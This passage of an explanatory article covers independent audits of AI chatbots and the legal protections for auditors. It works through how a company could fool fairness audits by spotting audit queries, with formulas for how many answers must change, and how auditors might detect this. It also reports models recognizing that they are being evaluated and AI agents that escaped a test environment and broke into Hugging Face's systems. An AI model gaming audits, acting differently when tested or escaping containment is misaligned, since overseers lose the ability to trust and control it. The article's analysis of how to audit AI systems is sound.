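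But Facebook's ranked feed was not operating as usual. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The 2023 paper didn't report these changes. Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

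This before-and-after comparison doesn't prove that the emergency changes caused the drop. The amount of election misinformation was changing at the same time, and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also had to rely on Meta's data, in their case the dataset of shared links.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Because they assigned users at random, their comparison still holds for the feed people had in those three months, but it may not describe Facebook's feed at other times. The journal *Science* published an editorial on this point, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* continued the argument, objecting that none of the original publications from Meta's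 collaborations with academics explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

Meta had an obvious reason to make changes during a disputed election, and Bagchi and colleagues don't show that it was trying to influence the study. They warn that a company could influence a study if it knew researchers were watching. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes aren't public, so outsiders can't correct for them.

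### How to pass a fairness test without being fair

Suppose a health chatbot tells 60% of men with certain symptoms to go to the hospital, but only 40% of women with the same symptoms. An auditor asks it about 200 men and 200 women with these symptoms, and will pass the chatbot if the gap is no more than five percentage points. The company recognizes the auditor's account and changes 30 of the replies to narrow the gap. If the sample otherwise matches the overall rates, the auditor will measure a gap of five points and pass the chatbot.

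| Who receives the replies | Men told to go | Women told to go | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| The auditor, if the company is honest | 120 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 20 points |
| The auditor, after 30 changes | 120 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 5 points |

The chatbot passes, and women who use it are no safer. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a general formula for the smallest number of answers a company has to change:

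changes ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

With 200 men and 200 women, the company could hide a gap 15 points above the limit by changing 0.15 × 200 = 30 of the 400 answers. Hiding a gap one point above the limit would take only two changes. Uneven groups make cheating easier. With 360 men and 40 women, the company could hide the same 15 points by changing six answers.

Godinot and colleagues also describe a real case, which Reuters first reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advertising library for scam advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams it found. This made the whole service appear to have fewer scams than it did, because Meta had removed the advertisements regulators were most likely to see.

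The papers on audit manipulation assume a dishonest company to find out what it could do without being caught. They don't report that any chatbot maker has faked answers to an audit.

### When the auditor can detect it

The most direct check is to find out what ordinary users receive. The auditor can ask volunteers to put some of the audit questions to the chatbot from their own accounts, then compare the replies. If the company has changed *m* of *n* audit answers, and the auditor has *k* such checks, the chance of catching at least one change is

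1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

where *q* is the chance that the company doesn't recognize a check question as a check. With *q* at 80% and 30 changed replies out of 400, five checks would catch the company 27% of the time, and 50 checks about 95% of the time. If it had changed only two replies, even 50 checks would catch it just 18% of the time.

This is harder with a chatbot because its replies to the same question can vary. The Stanford comparison found about 95% agreement between chat runs of the same question. At that rate, 50 checks would produce two or three mismatches even without cheating, so the auditor would have to repeat each question before accusing the company of cheating.

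An auditor might instead compare the company's answers with the correct ones. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied this approach in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. Their auditor has a set of questions with known answers and becomes suspicious if the company gets too many wrong. They proved that this fails if the company knows what the auditor will accept as plausible. If any set of answers is both fair and plausible, the company can send that set. An auditor who relies on a public benchmark gives the company this knowledge, which it can use to cheat.

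Keeping the reference answers secret helps only in some cases. If the correct answers are perfectly balanced between the groups, then by the theorem the auditor has no chance of detecting the best manipulation. The hospital example is such a case, because men and women with the same symptoms should get the same advice. The company's 30 changes may have replaced wrong advice with right advice, and someone checking for mistakes wouldn't find that suspicious. The auditor needs a record of what the chatbot tells other women.

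Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also ran simulations with US census records and photographs of celebrities, in which companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points between groups. When the model's task was to recognize smiling faces, the gap a company could hide shrank toward zero as the auditor asked more questions. Good models rarely make mistakes on such an easy task, so the auditor can treat even a few errors as suspicious. On the other tasks, companies could still hide some of the gap even when the auditor asked up to 5,000 questions.

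### Honest during the test, different afterward

A company could also answer every audit question honestly and then replace the model. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the new model must repeat the old answers to the audit questions, in case the auditor asks them again, but can answer all other questions differently.

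Researchers have proved that if a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than picking them at random. The gap between two groups can be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, a span of 200. Even if the auditor had asked a tenth of all possible questions about each group, two models that matched every recorded answer could still have gaps 180 points apart. A chatbot can receive a practically unlimited number of questions, so any audit covers far less than a tenth of them.

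This is a worst case. A company also wants its product to be useful, which limits how far it can change the answers. However, a second proof reached a similar conclusion for models that remain accurate. The experiments used small models on tables of data, such as students' exam results, and did not test language models. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should get more than the ability to ask questions. A simpler precaution is to repeat the audit at unannounced times with new questions, which would measure whichever model was then in use.

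### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose a way to stop a company from recognizing the audit questions. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of questions, perhaps 2,000, and the company commits to answers for all of them. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the answers using an encryption technique called private information retrieval, which prevents the company from learning which answers the auditor chose.

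To hide the 15-point gap in the hospital example, the company would have to change about 150 of the 2,000 answers, the same 7.5% as before. Even then, it would have only about an even chance of passing, because the gap in a random sample of 400 might be larger than in the full set. To be confident of passing, the company would have to change more answers, which would make the company easier to catch. In simulations with credit, criminal-justice and hate-speech data, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but it helped little where one group was very small.

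The method requires a company that agrees to take part, or a regulator that can force it to. An independent auditor can get some of the same protection by looking like an ordinary customer. Company rules against scripts and invented identities slow an audit down and may also remove this protection, because an auditor who follows them may have to use a form of access that identifies them to the company.

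Auditors may learn nothing from outputs alone if they have no record of what other users receive. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained software to detect when a company had answered one question with the model's reply to another. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, software given only the final answers scored about 0.5, however many questions it had. Software also given the model's internal calculations averaged about 0.7. The models were small and artificial, so these figures may not carry over to a chatbot.

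### When the model recognizes the test

A model may also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test, even if no one at the company intended this. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

Hiding the auditor's identity doesn't solve this problem, because the questions themselves can reveal the test. A tidy multiple-choice problem or a description of an implausible patient could do so even when sent from a volunteer's own account. Questions taken from donated conversations, with the donors' consent, should be harder to recognize as tests.

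### What outsiders can't test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for asking companies for more access. It distinguishes "white-box" access, which lets an auditor examine and modify the model, from "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, internal test results and records of how the company built the system.

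One argument for giving auditors a model's weights is that nobody can test every input. A model may behave well on thousands of questions and fail on one rare phrase, especially if somebody has planted a hidden trigger (a "backdoor"). Auditors with the weights can search for such failures mathematically instead of guessing at prompts. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether it still has dangerous abilities that it normally refuses to use.

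The table applies their argument to claims an auditor might want to make. Some entries are inferences.

| Claim | Is outside testing enough? | What the company would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gave this answer on this date | Yes | Nothing |
| It gives two groups of users different advice | Yes, if the company doesn't recognize the test | Nothing, though internal data may help explain why |
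| A filter, rather than the model, blocked an answer | Usually not | Separate access to the filter and the model |
| The model has dangerous abilities that it normally refuses to use | Only if a prompt happens to reveal them | The ability to retrain the model |
| The model has no hidden trigger | No | The weights, and even then certainty is unlikely |
| A bias came from the training data | No | The data and training records |
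| The company knew about a problem before release | No | Internal test results and documents |
| A given share of users received harmful advice | Only as an estimate | Usage records |

Other researchers defend outside testing as the necessary minimum. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that it gives concrete evidence about the specific system being tested and works regardless of the system's internals. They go too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. The results can mislead if the API differs from the chat interface or if the company recognizes the test.

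More access doesn't improve every audit. Goyal and colleagues found that it hardly helped measure fairness gaps, where asking more questions mattered more. It did help software detect lies by language models, but with full access, the software's score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on to an average of 0.67 on other kinds.

A company that grants access can also limit it. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report.

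## Which legal protections for auditors exist or have been proposed?

No US federal law specifically protects people who test a chatbot without the company's permission. They rely mainly on promises, such as the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research and some companies' statements that they won't sue. The Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI research from Section 1201, and Europe's right to platform data covers few AI products. Researchers have proposed a "safe harbor", a promise or law that would protect anyone who tests in good faith and meets set conditions. A bill before Congress would instead make the biggest AI companies hire auditors.

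### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises.

Under a *legal safe harbor*, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It agrees to treat their tests as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws, to make no claim under Section 1201, and to waive any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

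Under a *technical safe harbor*, a company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, even if the findings might hurt the company. It also promises to restore accounts it shouldn't have closed.

Both promises cover tests for any undesirable behavior, including replies that the usage policy bans. A researcher could therefore try to jailbreak a chatbot to see whether it will write hate speech. In return, the researcher must avoid harming users or disrupting the service, report flaws promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. Anyone who comes across other people's data must stop, report it and delete all copies.

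The 90-day delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but not for one that voters need to know about. If Dewey Square Group had waited 90 days to publish its October findings on answers to voting questions, they would have come out after the midterms. A better rule would delay only the details that help an attacker.

Companies can't exempt researchers from criminal law, and producing some kinds of images is illegal even for a researcher testing whether a model will do it. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments for guidance and, where appropriate, a government safe harbor. Three of them repeated the call in a June 2024 memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre). Longpre and colleagues report that hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the original proposal.

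### The model from software security

Software companies have made similar promises to people who look for security flaws. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to take legal action over accidental or good-faith violations of the rules of its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders who report flaws. It also gives researchers a limited exemption from its site policies and won't pass their names to an affected third party without written permission.

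The comparison between security research and AI auditing works best for flaws that one example can prove, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's conversation. But an auditor may need thousands of replies to show that a chatbot tends to flatter patients, and the company can't fix that tendency by blocking one prompt. A safe harbor for AI research therefore has to allow large-scale testing, which ordinary bug bounties have less need to allow.

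A follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Longpre also led, deals more with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and shared rules of conduct for researchers. It also recommends that companies set up broad disclosure programs with legal safe harbors, and calls for a system to pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect. A jailbreak found in one chatbot often works on others, and on products that other businesses built with the same model. Researchers may now have to find and contact each company separately.

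*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

### Who would vet the researchers?

Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide who gets access, so that companies could tell researchers' accounts from attackers'. They proposed starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that already shares companies' computing credits with researchers. Each partner institution would get its own API keys and would be responsible for any misuse of them.

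A company unwilling to give up that much control could check accounts after a problem arises:

1. The researcher registers the study in advance, giving a name, institution, API key, topics and timetable.
2. If the company's software flags an account, staff look for a matching registration. If there is none, they may suspend the account.
3. If there is one, they check whether the institution is a recognized one, whether the violations fit the plan, and whether the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
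4. A suspended researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who decides within a fixed time such as 30 days.

This would work for a university laboratory but might not protect a freelancer. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, is the only one of the paper's 23 authors listed without an institution, so he might not have qualified for the protection.

Registration also identifies the auditor's account to the company, which could then manipulate the test. A university or other third party could reduce this risk by holding the registration under seal and showing it to the company only after the company suspends the account. The auditor would still lose some time to the suspension.

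### What companies offer

Researcher access programs usually provide free credits or deeper access to a model, and the company chooses who gets in. In 2024, applicants to some programs never learned that they had been rejected, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. When Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI about research exemptions from its usage policy, they got no reply.

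OpenAI, Google and Meta had bug bounties by 2024, mostly for traditional security flaws. Cohere went further and allowed "intentional stress testing" of its API if testers reported harmful replies, though it made no explicit legal promise. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical safety test. OpenAI selected the participants, and a nondisclosure agreement covered their prompts and findings. Such a bounty can help a company fix a safeguard, but it doesn't let outsiders tell the public how well the safeguard works.

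The broadest written protection is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that companies can adopt. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched it on January 20. The statement protects people who probe a model's behavior, look for unintended replies or try to get past its safeguards. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the statement builds on the Justice Department's policy.

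A company that adopts the statement can't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne tells them to look to common best practice. This is a clear improvement on Meta's and Anthropic's 2024 policies, in which the companies reserved "sole discretion" over good faith. A company that adopts the statement also can't withdraw protection from research already done.

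Each company has to opt in to HackerOne's safe harbor, and opting in doesn't change which of its products are open to testing, so a company could adopt it and leave its chatbot out. HackerOne's guidelines promise protection from legal action but don't mention account closures. They also don't guarantee a right to publish, so whether researchers can publish depends on each company's own rules.

### The dispute over publishing reviews

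Since September 2026, the companies have made their biggest offers to evaluators who work inside them. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome such "embedded" evaluators, and a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for the arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Anthropic picked and pays Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI said it would let outside groups test models during training but named no partner and set no access terms, according to Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026).

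Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) quotes two people who said that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

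Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). In the same article, OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

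Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping rivals from learning how they train a model. But another person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that the same information may show how dangerous the model is. It helps to let evaluators disclose that a company made large cuts to their report, but readers still can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result, so someone other than the company should be able to check.

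Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that audits of the most advanced AI companies need "deep, secure access" to nonpublic information. They accept that the public may see only a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators see the full one. To protect auditors' independence, they want public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

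They also recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith research and auditing, but only for auditors who follow established best practices. That condition could exclude careless testers, but also competent outsiders if "best practices" came to mean the practices of accredited firms with inside access.

An uninvited auditor gives up access to the model's internals but keeps control over the report. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could also bargain over queries and computing power, since more of either can sometimes substitute for access to internals. Extra queries helped most in their fairness simulations, so a company might help a fairness audit just by raising a message cap, which would reveal few trade secrets.

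### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, with three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House sent it to two committees, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill concerning "catastrophic risk", which mainly means the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. That definition would not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of poor patients slightly worse advice.

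Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety plans. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result.

The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would judge whether the plan itself is good enough and report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months. The company would publish a redacted version and explain the redactions. If federal or participating state officials thought a redaction went too far, the department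 would review it. This is better than leaving redactions entirely to the company, although the bill doesn't let the verifier or the public request a review.

The bill would shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits, but mainly those brought by people harmed in a catastrophe involving a model the verifier assessed. It wouldn't stop a company from suing an outsider for breaking its terms of service, or from closing the outsider's account. Members of the public could confidentially report critical safety incidents, but officials would be required to review only the reports from developers. A June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, listed whistleblower protections in its contents, but the FRONTIER Act has no section on them.

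The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk, including duties to give auditors access. States could still pass child-protection laws and enforce general contract law. A state might therefore be able to make bans on good-faith testing unenforceable through a general rule that didn't single out AI developers.

Several states are considering the licensed-verifier model through bills, studies and pilots, according to an opinion article by an advocate at Fathom, the group that developed it (Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*). These verifiers, too, would be appointed auditors. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a Senate bill first proposed in 2021, is a closer precedent for protecting outsiders, though it wasn't written for chatbots. Versions of it would have protected researchers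 and journalists who scraped social networks, used research accounts or collected donated data, as long as they took steps to protect privacy.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester? | What may they test? | May they publish freely? | Does it cover uninvited audits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbors proposed in 2024 | Nobody, for protection from lawsuits; vetting or registration, for protection of accounts | Any undesirable behavior | Yes, usually after 90 days | Yes |
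| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Nobody, once a company adopts it | Products the company lists | Depends on the company's rules | Yes, for those products |
| Justice Department policy | Nobody | Security flaws; it also protects most simple breaches of terms | Not addressed | Yes, but only from federal CFAA charges |
| Researcher access programs | The company | What the company approves | Depends on the program | No |
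| OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty (2025) | OpenAI | Ten set questions | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | What the two sides agree | Disputed | No |
| FRONTIER Act | The company, from a licensed list for the largest developers' verifiers | Control of catastrophic risks | No; the company publishes a redacted report | No |

### Objections to a safe harbor

One objection to a safe harbor is that someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor protects only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules, and that a court could check this afterward. This is a good answer for lawsuits but a weaker one for account suspensions, because the person may have the instructions by the time anyone checks the claim. A company could make a narrower promise to keep auditors' accounts open but leave all the filters on. Auditors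 would then face the same safeguards as other users, which is what a test of the product should measure. Longpre and colleagues also wanted more evidence on these trade-offs.

A safe harbor raises privacy concerns because a tester looking for leaks may see strangers' conversations. The duty to stop, report and delete addresses accidental exposure, but a company's safe harbor promise wouldn't exempt anyone from privacy law or protect the people mentioned in donated conversations. Most chatbot audits only collect replies to the auditor's own questions, so privacy justifies conditions on some methods but not refusing a safe harbor altogether.

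**Favoritism in vetting.** Moving vetting from companies to universities would reduce the companies' influence, but a company could still accept only a few friendly universities. Other vetters have problems too. Critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Officials at the Commerce Department's AI center, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2022 proposal for social media research avoids much of this problem by protecting anyone who follows the rules. That approach suits protection from lawsuits, because a court can look at what the person did, but it is harder to apply to accounts, where the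 company has to decide quickly.

A company can end voluntary access at any time, even when the auditor is a government. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. HackerOne's rule against retroactive withdrawal protects a finished study, but a company can still leave the program before the next study begins. A statute would be harder to withdraw. It would have to protect auditors from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because a company that can't sue an auditor can still suspend the auditor's account.
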